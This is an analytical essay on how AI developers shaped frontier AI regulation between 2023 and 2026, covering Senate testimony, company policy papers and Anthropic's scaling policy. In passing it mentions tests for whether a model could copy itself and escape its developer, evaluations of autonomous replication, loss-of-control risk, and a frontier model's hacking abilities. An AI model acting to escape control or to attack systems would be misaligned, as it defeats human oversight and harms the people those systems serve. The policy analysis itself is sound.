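The first experiments came early in 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better on tasks related to making a biological threat, but the difference was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan fictional attacks with or without a language model, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both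 results fit what Amodei had said about existing models, but neither experiment could test a prediction about the models of 2025 and 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic still described the advantage of AI models over ordinary software and internet tools as "relatively small", although growing rapidly.

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do so. In June 2026, as the forecast period was ending, almost three years after the testimony, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cybersecurity risks that had already appeared.

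Developers had added guardrails in the meantime, so the absence of a catastrophe does not refute Amodei's forecast of what would happen without them. A fair test would compare novices' laboratory work with and without an unrestricted model. On the available evidence, he was right about the direction, though perhaps a little early on the date. A legislator who took his testimony as advice to have protections ready by 2026 would not have been badly misled.

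### What early rules might get wrong

Dickinson makes a broad case for waiting. He says people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, a pattern he traces from the printing press through comic books and video games to ChatGPT. He argues that legislators who act while they are afraid have to guess where the technology is going, and cannot gather the scattered and changing information that a good detailed rule would need. Agencies then leave their rules in place because amending them is so laborious, a tendency that administrative lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would mostly rely on general law, such as the law of fraud, which judges adapt one case at a time.

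Both sides can thus appeal to slow lawmaking. Supporters of early legislation want to start now because a statute takes years, while Dickinson fears that a premature rule will survive for years after it stops making sense. His remedy works best where there are many cases to learn from, as with fraud. Rare and severe accidents provide much less experience, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes about nuclear power. Judges would have too few cases to refine a rule on AI-assisted epidemics. Comic books and video games are also weak precedents for a technology whose makers say it may help people build weapons.

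Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana put the worry more bluntly in May 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and harming the technology, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. Congress's ignorance is a reason to wait, but the danger of such misuse makes delay risky, and Kennedy went on to demand specific rules from each witness. Graham preferred to leave the details to an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Its expert staff would know more than most senators, though their rules could also become hard to change.

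In 2023 Amodei suggested that Congress require new models to pass safety tests before release, but he later accepted part of the case for waiting. In his 2026 essay, which cites the Collingridge dilemma, he writes that legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 was at high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this problem several times in its own voluntary safety policy, where a rigid list of requirements could take up most of the compliance work and leave out some of the biggest risks. He adds that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

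Amodei's testimony suggests that the dangers were easier to foresee than this implies. In 2023 he wanted tests to give priority to biology, cybersecurity and radiological materials, and to measure whether a system might escape control. The legislative framework that accompanied the 2026 essay (Anthropic, 2026) again lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds only automated research that could make those three worse. But legislators in 2023 lacked reliable ways to measure these dangers, and Amodei had told them that the science of testing was "in its infancy". A statute that prescribed particular tests would probably have become outdated, and one that named the risks and left the tests to an agency would have had a better chance of remaining useful.

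### Laws that legislators can correct

A legislature can act with much less certainty if it can fix its mistakes later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-aimed rule benefits society by 10 points a year and a badly aimed one harms it by 4, and that in two years legislators will know enough to write a good rule. If they can then replace a bad early rule, they should act now whenever their chance of getting it right exceeds 4 ÷ 14, or about 29 percent.

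Now suppose that any law legislators pass will stay unchanged for ten years. Over that decade, a good rule passed today is worth 100 points and a bad one is worth minus 40, while waiting two years and then passing a good rule is worth 80. Acting now is better only if the chance of getting it right exceeds about 86 percent. But if there is an even chance that the industry will be strong enough by then to block any law, waiting is worth only 40 points on average, and the required chance drops to about 57 percent. The dispute over timing is therefore largely about whether bad laws or harmful technologies are harder to get rid of.

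Supporters of early action have suggested ways to limit the harm from a mistaken law. Anthropic proposed in 2024 that companies should have to publish their safety policies and their risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some means of checking that the statements were accurate. This would waste some staff time if the risks turned out to be exaggerated, but it would give legislators evidence for a stricter law if the risks were real. Legislators would learn less by only waiting, because outsiders had no way to verify whether a company was following its own policy. However, a developer can comply fully with a reporting duty and still release a dangerous model.

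A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Section 230 has none. If it had expired after ten years, Congress would have had to reconsider it in 2006, when Facebook was two years old. But the gridlock that protects a bad law from repeal can also prevent the renewal of a useful one. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after it passed, and Congress has not restored it. A milder option is regular review, as in Anthropic's 2026 framework, under which an agency would reconsider at least once a year which developers the law covers.

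Legislators can also write duties that apply only once a model reaches a defined level of danger. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" structure and has used it since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger security and safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a law does not depend on predicting when dangerous models will arrive, so an early forecast does little harm if it is wrong.

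Rules triggered by capability are attractive in principle, but they depend on a test that can detect the danger. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with such rules for almost three years, yet it still proposed to define covered developers by size. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic said only that it "may make sense" to add a capability threshold over time.

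### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, arguing that the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". It warned that delay might lead to hurried laws that hampered progress and still failed to prevent harm. The company did not explain why it chose eighteen months, but the period ended on 30 April 2026, near the end of the two to three years in Amodei's forecast.

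Anthropic's main evidence was the speed of recent progress. On the hardest section of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the best score Anthropic cited rose from 38.8 percent in November 2023 to 77.3 percent in September 2024, while human experts scored 81.2 percent. Britain's AI Safety Institute had found that several models matched people with doctorates on science questions. These results show that models were quickly acquiring expert knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that models could help someone build a weapon, because that also takes materials and practical skill.

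Congress passed no general law on frontier safety before the deadline. Anthropic had suggested that states could act as a backstop, and some did. Amodei lists transparency laws in California and New York from 2025 and one in Illinois from early 2026, all of which Anthropic supported. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

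Serious risks appeared at about the time Anthropic had expected. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that they had become undeniable in recent months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Amodei was assessing his own company's product and forecast, but the break-in at Hugging Face that July, which METR investigated, is more independent evidence that frontier models had become capable attackers.

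Anthropic was less accurate about politics, since a closing window implied that governments would find it harder to act once they had missed the date. Yet in June 2026 Amodei found policymakers "unusually open" to forward-looking measures, because the dangers were now visible and the public had turned against unregulated AI. Under Collingridge's dilemma, resistance would be expected to grow as the industry became richer and more entrenched, but public alarm had grown as well. Delay had not made regulation impossible, but it meant that when models with serious offensive abilities arrived, no American statute written for frontier AI required them to pass a safety test before release.

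## What developers told legislatures in 2023

Developers asked Congress for a compulsory safety test in 2023. They made most of their case to the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, which held hearings on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Five of the nine witnesses worked for companies: Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Brad Smith (president of Microsoft) and William Dally (chief scientist at the chip designer Nvidia). The other four were academics: Marcus, Bengio, Russell and Woodrow Hartzog (a law professor at Boston University).

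Senators at the Judiciary Committee's May hearing found it odd that companies were asking to be regulated. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Blumenthal thought the witnesses were sincere, but he had heard many industries welcome rules in general and then object to every specific proposal. The companies' support for regulation therefore meant little until they said which rules they wanted, and they differed a good deal on that.

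### Altman's licensing plan

Altman brought up licensing before anyone asked. In his opening statement he suggested that the government combine licences and tests for the development and release of models above a certain level of capability. Kennedy later asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", and Altman gave him three:

1. A new agency would license any work above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
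2. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. One of Altman's examples was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit models against those standards, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Kennedy asked whether Altman, whose company would be subject to such rules, would be qualified to administer them. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. He then offered to send Kennedy the names of people who were qualified. Blumenthal described the underlying problem later in the hearing, saying that companies' scientists would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked scientific expertise of its own.

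Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models the law would cover. Altman said a limit on training compute would be easiest, but he would prefer a list of dangerous capabilities. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement to Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Marcus had already told the hearing about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which existing language models changed their users' opinions. Altman's list, read literally, might therefore have covered products OpenAI was already selling.

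Altman was answering off the cuff and had offered to send Ossoff a more considered answer. But the plan he described to Hirono would have left ChatGPT as it was and applied to later, more powerful systems. That fits the usual definition of frontier AI, which includes future models. It also meant that OpenAI was asking for a law that would place little burden on it at first.

Altman wanted to spare small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. He told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google and the few others in the lead. He thought small developers would still need some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm. In September Smith gave an example of a dangerous model that an exemption based on size would leave unregulated. A university researcher builds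 an open model that does only four things well, and one of them helps somebody create a virus that spreads around the world.

### IBM's refusal and Marcus's safety review

Montgomery, by contrast, asked Congress on IBM's behalf to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the likely effects on the public, including bias, and attest that they had done so. IBM sold mainly to other businesses, and Montgomery said repeatedly that it had no consumer platform.

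Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she said. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery explained to Coons that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency might delay action on present risks. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

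Later that morning, Booker compared AI with the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and asked IBM's witness whether she could imagine a need for a specialised AI agency. "Oh, absolutely," she said. He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right one. She talked about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, and ended with "So, yes." The record can therefore be cited to show IBM either supporting or opposing a new agency, though her answer to Graham is closer to the policy she had come to present.

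Marcus thought the large companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us." He wanted AI systems reviewed before wide release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. Qualified outsiders would examine the developer's safety case, which would have to explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. As he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI.

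Altman and Marcus both wanted tests and outside experts, but Marcus insisted that independent scientists see the systems before release and that companies disclose their training data. He pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on. Without that information, a tester cannot easily tell whether a model has solved a problem or remembered the answer from training. Altman supported publishing test results and known weaknesses, but his three rules did not require companies to disclose training data.

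### Amodei's three requests

By July the subcommittee had heard a good deal about licences. Amodei put more emphasis on tests and on whether they would work. Hendrix's transcript records three requests:

1. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on company servers, which criminals or foreign states might steal.
2. New models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, and outside experts and government national security staff should carry out some of them.
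3. Congress should pay for research on measurement, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards, and through a proposed research facility that would give academics access to computing power.

The requests depended on one another. Amodei said that controls on the supply chain would give the United States "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. He conceded in his written testimony that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Chief executives rarely say this about rules they are requesting, and it makes his request more credible. But the supply chain controls would also have held back foreign competitors, so he was not offering to slow down alone.

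He thought that without better measurement, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Anthropic had learned from its own biological tests, which were the basis of his forecast to the Senate, that a test can look reliable but miss what a specialist would find. He therefore wanted rules that could be updated as knowledge improved, as aviation rules had to be when engineers were still learning why aircraft crashed. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or existing ones should run the tests, provided that it happened fast.

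Russell, who testified alongside Amodei, denied any real trade-off between safety and innovation, arguing that a system that harms people is not good AI. His argument is persuasive about the finished product, but a developer still has to spend time and money finding out whether a system is harmful, and Amodei was referring to that delay.

Russell went further than Amodei on enforcement. Besides licences, outside tests and a national agency, he wanted the government to remove from the market any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. The company could sell the system again only after showing that it would never repeat the violation. Russell estimated that investors were putting $10 billion a month into companies pursuing human-level AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No agency could match that spending, but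 the threat of a recall would make companies use some of the money to understand their own systems. The sanction is harsh, since no existing method could prove that a language model would never repeat a mistake, but Russell said this difficulty was no excuse.

Bengio asked senators to require people and organisations that work with powerful AI to hold licences, assess harm and admit independent auditors. He guessed that good regulation and liability could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. He did not explain the calculation to the senators, so the figure shows little beyond how much he hoped regulation would achieve. He did not expect any law to stop everyone, and proposed that non-profit laboratories in several allied countries develop defences. He said governments and companies together should spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

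A week earlier, on 18 July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a related case to the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He said governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies, and that the world had no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. He wanted governments to build their own ability to run such tests, which was close to Amodei's third request. But the Council has no laboratories to fund, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The meeting was a briefing and produced no resolution.

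### Microsoft and Nvidia disagree

Before the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law. Its main elements were licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, export controls, transparency rules and liability for harm. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), which introduces Smith's written testimony, quotes him calling the framework "a strong and positive step".

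According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, Smith said in person that licences were "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios". He compared an advanced model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it. He also wanted AI that controls systems such as power grids to have safety brakes, a means of shutting it down or overriding it. He expected existing agencies such as the FDA to judge AI in their own fields.

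When Ossoff asked what the licence would permit, Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy a model, though developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. Altman's opening statement in May had covered development as well as release. A licence needed only for deployment would not have covered the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

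Dally was the least worried of the company witnesses. He called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality", arguing that a program can do harm only if somebody connects its output to something harmful. He proposed keeping a human between the model and any serious consequence. He accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors but thought controlling the creation of models was impractical. He said that developers who could not build models in the United States would build them elsewhere, and that anyone could carry a finished model away on a USB drive.

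Dally also said that no country or company controlled "a chokepoint to AI development", but Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the United States leverage to set international standards. Amodei had told it in July that hardware had far more bottlenecks than software, and that a very large fraction of AI chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Altman and Amodei had the stronger case in 2023. Dally was right that other companies could design AI chips, but they still needed a factory to make them.

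Each position suited the company that held it. Nvidia would lose sales to export controls, and Dally warned that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers and that software engineers would follow them. Smith suggested allowing Nvidia's chips into some countries that Washington had doubts about, provided that a trusted and licensed company ran the data centre and knew its customers. Microsoft ran data centres of that kind. The companies' interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they gave senators reason to check those arguments with someone who had no financial stake.

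Hartzog was the only witness that day who did not work for a technology company. He thought AI policy so far had relied on industry-led "half measures", such as transparency, reducing bias and ethical principles. Audits and certification were necessary too, he said, but companies could treat them as a formality and keep profiting from a harmful business. He wanted liability for defective design, duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data companies use, and outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He said that senators who begin with guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all, a question none of the company witnesses had raised about their own main products.

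### What they volunteered and what they agreed to

The table compares the nine witnesses. V marks a position a witness volunteered or gave in reply to an open question, and Q marks a response to a senator's proposal or specific question.

| | New agency | Licensing | Tests before release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman, OpenAI** | Yes (Q) | Yes, for the most capable models (V) | Yes (V) | Companies bear responsibility, details undecided (Q) |
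| **Montgomery, IBM** | No, then softer (Q) | For some tools, potentially (Q) | Impact assessments for high-risk uses (V) | Duty of reasonable care (Q) |
| **Marcus** | Yes, at cabinet level (V) | Yes, after a safety case (Q) | Yes, with independent scientists (V) | Yes, but too slow alone (Q) |
| **Amodei, Anthropic** | Neutral (V) | Did not request it by name | Yes, partly by outside experts (V) | Panel nodded at private lawsuits (Q) |
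| **Bengio** | Yes (V) | Yes, for people and organisations (V) | Yes, with independent audits (V) | Yes (V) |
| **Russell** | Yes (V) | Yes (V) | Yes, by third parties (V) | Yes, including for open models (V) |
| **Smith, Microsoft** | Yes (V) | Yes, mostly to deploy (V) | Yes, before a licence (Q) | A role for the courts (V) |
| **Dally, Nvidia** | No position | For some high-risk uses (V) | Described Nvidia's own tests (Q) | Makers and users responsible (V) |
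| **Hartzog** | No position | No position, but wanted some bans (V) | Audits necessary but insufficient (V) | Yes, for defective design (V) |

Altman did not mention a new agency in his opening statement, though he is now widely associated with the idea. Marcus proposed it first, in reply to Durbin. Graham then asked Altman whether he agreed that an agency was the simplest and most effective answer, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". When Kennedy later asked him for three rules, Altman listed the agency first. Senators thus helped shape what he asked for, although he may well have favoured an agency all along, since it is the obvious body to issue the licences he had proposed.

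Agreement under questioning could be even less substantial. In July, Blumenthal told the panel that he hoped they would support letting private citizens sue, acknowledged that they were not lawyers, and said, "I see nodding heads for the record." The transcript does not show who nodded, and nobody discussed what a plaintiff would have to prove. The panel also nodded at mandatory reporting of AI failures, but on that proposal Amodei also said that he saw no serious trade-off with innovation, which makes his support easier to rely on.

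The company witnesses were more guarded when senators asked about their existing products. In May, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman to commit OpenAI to getting consent before training on musicians' copyrighted work. He did not commit, replying that creators should have control and benefit, but that the song generator she had tried was only a research release. He told Ossoff that people should be able to keep their data out of training, then explained that he meant what they type into ChatGPT, not what is already on the public web.

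Smith had a similar exchange with Hawley, who wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot from 13. Smith defended its use by schoolchildren learning algebra, and said his staff's one rule for him was "Don't go out and make news without talking to them first." When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he was not asking for trust and pointed to the licensing obligation, which Hawley reminded him did not yet exist. Both men were readier to endorse a licensing system that Congress had yet to design than a specific restriction they could have adopted that week. They did accept some rules for existing products, such as labels on AI-generated images, and a company can have good reasons for refusing to change a product on the spot.

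### From testimony to a bill

Blumenthal's office announced the third hearing in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which quoted him as saying that executives and experts "will help us shape legislation". His own statements suggest that they did. When he opened the May hearing, he called for testing, disclosure, limits on some uses and liability, but not for licences or a new agency. In July he said he had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was necessary, and he listed licensing among the ideas gaining support in both parties. The September framework included both, and he told that month's hearing that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others".

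Legislators also drew on ideas they had held before the hearings. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Blumenthal had wanted to abolish Section 230 for about fifteen years. Blumenthal still credited the earlier witnesses when he described the bill he and Hawley had introduced to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. The companies' influence is easier to see on licensing, which Altman suggested in the first few minutes of his testimony.

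Testifying in public also exposed the companies to questions they had not chosen. The day after Smith appeared, other technology executives met senators in private, and Hawley thanked Smith for being willing to answer in front of the press. The hearings were transcribed, so anyone can compare Altman's answers with what he told the Senate in 2025. But witnesses under oath had to tell the truth, which did not commit their companies to a policy. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI preferred subscriptions to advertising, and when Booker asked whether it would ever sell advertisements, he answered, "I wouldn't say never."

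Three hearings did not settle what the law would cover. In May, Ossoff asked Altman to define the technology that Congress should regulate. In September, he asked Smith whether the test should be a model's rank among its competitors or a fixed level of capability, and Smith said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on it. Dally thought the answer depended on the application. When Hirono asked what would count as a full measure rather than a half measure, Smith said they would have to define both, but he bet everyone could agree that half measures were not good enough.

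Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but the year ended without a federal licensing law. Kennedy, who had asked questions at two of the hearings, told his colleagues that they were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill. He expected small steps, and was himself sponsoring a bill that would require companies to tell consumers when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

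## The policy papers developers published

Several developers described in writing what a law should require, in more detail than a hearing allowed. Some wrote their own policy papers, and others replied to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on technology policy. In April 2023 the agency asked the public 34 questions about audits, assessments and other ways of holding AI companies accountable. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. According to NTIA's final report, companies and trade associations made up about 48 percent of the institutions that replied, and nonprofit advocates about 37 percent.

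Nearly all the technology companies wanted some regulation, but they disagreed about whether the law should apply to powerful models themselves or only to how people use them.

### Licences for models and data centres

Six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a plan for overseeing AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They called it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to admit the new authority's inspectors, undergo audits and safety tests, and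 accept limits on deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it compulsory.

Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The founders placed the systems of 2023 below it because they considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies.

The founders also suggested that the world might agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth in frontier capability. Altman had just told senators that he doubted the value of a six-month pause, yet such a limit could bind his company for much longer. But the founders gave no figure, and nobody had a unit for measuring growth in capability. The nearest AI equivalents to the uranium that nuclear inspectors can weigh are chips and electricity, and the founders did propose tracking computing power and energy use.

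Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May with a foreword by Smith, endorsed Altman's call for licences and described in more detail how they would work. It divided the industry into three layers. Existing law would continue to govern applications, such as a bank's use of AI to approve mortgages. A new agency would license the training and deployment of "highly capable" models. To get a licence, a developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, and have both its own experts and outsiders test the model before release. It would then have to keep monitoring the model in use.

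The third layer was the data centre. Its operator would also need a licence, which would depend on cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls. Microsoft borrowed banking's "know your customer" rule, under which banks check who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. A data centre might have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. This would help a regulator find developers that don't come forward themselves. It would do less to control finished models, which Microsoft conceded were trivially easy to move across borders.

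Microsoft wanted to define highly capable models by what they could do. Nobody yet knew how to write such a definition, so the company suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it "in short order".

### Registration and compulsory tests

Anthropic asked for many of the same duties without a licensing agency. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted in June in reply to the consultation, the company proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with their own government before starting them. Developers would state the model's size, the computing power, the expected completion date, the safety plan and the procedure for halting the run. Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ operations as a plausible minimum for registration, which by common estimates was more than any model released by then had used.

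Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to let outside experts try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. The government would eventually set a risk threshold. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. This comes close to requiring a licence for the riskiest models, while developers of other models would only have to show that they had complied.

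Anthropic's comment was not entirely consistent about compute. In one answer, Anthropic rejected thresholds based on size or computing power, arguing that a model's danger depends on what it can do. In others, it used 10²⁶ operations as the trigger for registration and review. Anthropic described compute as a stopgap until better tests exist, and the two positions are compatible only if it is treated that way.

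Those tests were far from ready. Anthropic reported that seven doctoral students and a professor had spent six months building one benchmark for social bias. Since November 2022 it had also worked with the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether its model could spread and acquire resources on its own. Anthropic found that outside auditors still relied heavily on the developer's staff, who knew best how to draw out a model's abilities. This reliance makes auditors only partly independent. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff, which might spread the expertise but could also bring the two sides closer.

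### Existing regulators, business users and open models

Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, proposed regulating AI according to its application. It defined a high-risk system as one intended for a use that could significantly harm people or property or cut off access to essential services. The developer of such a system would have to document the known risks, obtain an expert assessment and disclose the results, except for trade secrets. The experts could be "internal or external", so a company could use its own staff. For the models themselves, Google asked governments only to "consider thresholds" above which AI might need more oversight.

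Google was more pointed in its June reply to the consultation, preferring that NIST advise each industry's existing regulators, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. It argued that AI raises different issues in banking than in health care, and that regulators who know those industries can deal with them better. Google had already advised governments in 2020 to look first to existing regulators, so its position was not a response to Altman.

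NIST, however, writes voluntary standards and cannot punish anyone. In its *Statement on Google's AI Principles*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported a central body with real regulatory authority and doubted that twenty separate agencies would understand a general-purpose model. This objection is strongest for frontier models, because they belong to no particular industry until somebody uses them. Even so, the consultation's outcome was closer to Google's plan than to OpenAI's. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reported support among commenters for both sector-specific rules and cross-sector expertise.

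IBM had been calling for "precision regulation" since it introduced the phrase in a January 2020 policy paper. The paper contained much of what Montgomery later told the Senate, as well as a proposal to require companies to explain their AI's decisions. In September 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly opposed licensing and supported open development. He also said companies that create or deploy AI should be liable for the harm it causes.

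Meta made its case mostly through what it released. In July it published Llama 2, the successor to the model whose weights had leaked earlier that year, and let most companies use it commercially for free. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness improves safety because more people can find and fix a model's faults. But faults are harder to fix once thousands of people have their own copies. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that existing models were far less capable than the ones people feared. That supports releasing Llama 2, but it does not settle what to do about a later model that is dangerous.

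| | What the rules would cover | Who would regulate | What a developer would have to do | Who would be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | National bodies, then an international authority | Accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment | Companies and open-source projects below the threshold |
| **Microsoft** | Highly capable models and their data centres | A new agency, with existing regulators for applications | Get a licence, give notice of large training runs, test before release, monitor afterwards | Less capable models |
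| **Anthropic** | Large training runs and advanced models | The developer's own government, with standards from NIST | Register runs, admit outside testers, halt deployment if safeguards fall short | Smaller runs, from registration |
| **Google** | High-risk applications | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST | Document and assess risks, disclose results | Lower-risk applications |
| **IBM** | Particular uses, according to risk | Existing regulators | Disclose AI use, explain decisions, test for bias | Low-risk uses, from the stricter duties |
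| **Meta** | No special category for powerful models | No new regulator | Test and share information voluntarily | Open models, from limits on release |

Suppose a start-up rents chips, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. Under Microsoft's plan, it would probably need a licence before training, and the data centre might report it for not having one. Publishing the weights would be hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor the model afterwards. Under Anthropic's plan, the start-up would register the run and admit outside testers, and it could publish the weights if the model fell below the risk threshold. Under Google's and IBM's plans, it would face few requirements until somebody used the model for something like diagnosing patients. OpenAI's founders had not set their threshold, so it was unclear whether their plan covered the start-up.

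### Who wrote "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July, Anderljung and colleagues brought several of these ideas together. They described three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. They also proposed an initial set of standards, including risk assessments, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring after release.

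The paper has 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer. A ninth worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The other 15 came mostly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not imply that a person or their employer endorsed every claim. Contributions ranged from writing the text to joining a workshop on a draft.

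Such a mixture has practical advantages. People inside a developer know how a training run proceeds, when a test is feasible and what a company can hide, and in 2023 few outsiders did. Lawyers and economists know how a rule can fail in practice. The disclaimer reflected a real difference of opinion with the companies. Microsoft and OpenAI had already endorsed licensing, while the joint paper treated it as one possibility and warned about overregulation. A few weeks after Google had argued against a Department of AI, DeepMind researchers signed a paper that discussed licences and a supervisory authority.

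Joint authorship also makes the paper hard to evaluate. A legislator cannot tell which recommendations the OpenAI employees supported, or whether somebody dropped a proposal because an employer would have disliked it. OpenAI can cite the paper as a sign of its seriousness without being bound by it. No author listed Meta as an affiliation, although rules on the spread of model weights would have affected Meta more than most. This doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong, and readers can check most of the arguments without knowing who wrote them. Affiliations matter more for judgements that are harder to check, such as which risks deserve attention first.

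### A company's own policy as a draft for law

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, applied only to Anthropic but had much of the structure of a statute. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

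The policy required Anthropic to test for the next level whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had risen fourfold, and at least every three months. A run that ended with 64 times the effective compute of the last tested model would need tests at 4, 16 and 64 times. If a model reached a level for which Anthropic had not prepared the required security and safeguards, the company would have to pause training until it had.

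A legislator could adopt the trigger, the testing timetable, the required safeguards and the consequence of failing to meet them. Anthropic's comment in June had outlined a similar rule for the whole industry, with a risk threshold and a halt to deployment. The September policy added a pause in training but left out the regulator. Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval. A law would need an outside body to judge the results and a penalty for developers that did not comply. At the Bletchley summit in November, Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and said he did not want Anthropic's version copied into law word for word.

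Trying out a rule inside a company can expose faults before the rule binds everyone. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, but could not rule it out. A statute has to state what happens in that case, and a drafter who had never run the tests might not think of it. But the company that writes the prototype has already paid to comply with it, while a rival with different methods would have to change them.

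Legislators can avoid imposing one company's methods on the others by requiring every large developer to write, publish and follow its own policy, as California did in 2025. But each developer can then choose how demanding its policy will be.

### How far the plans followed the money

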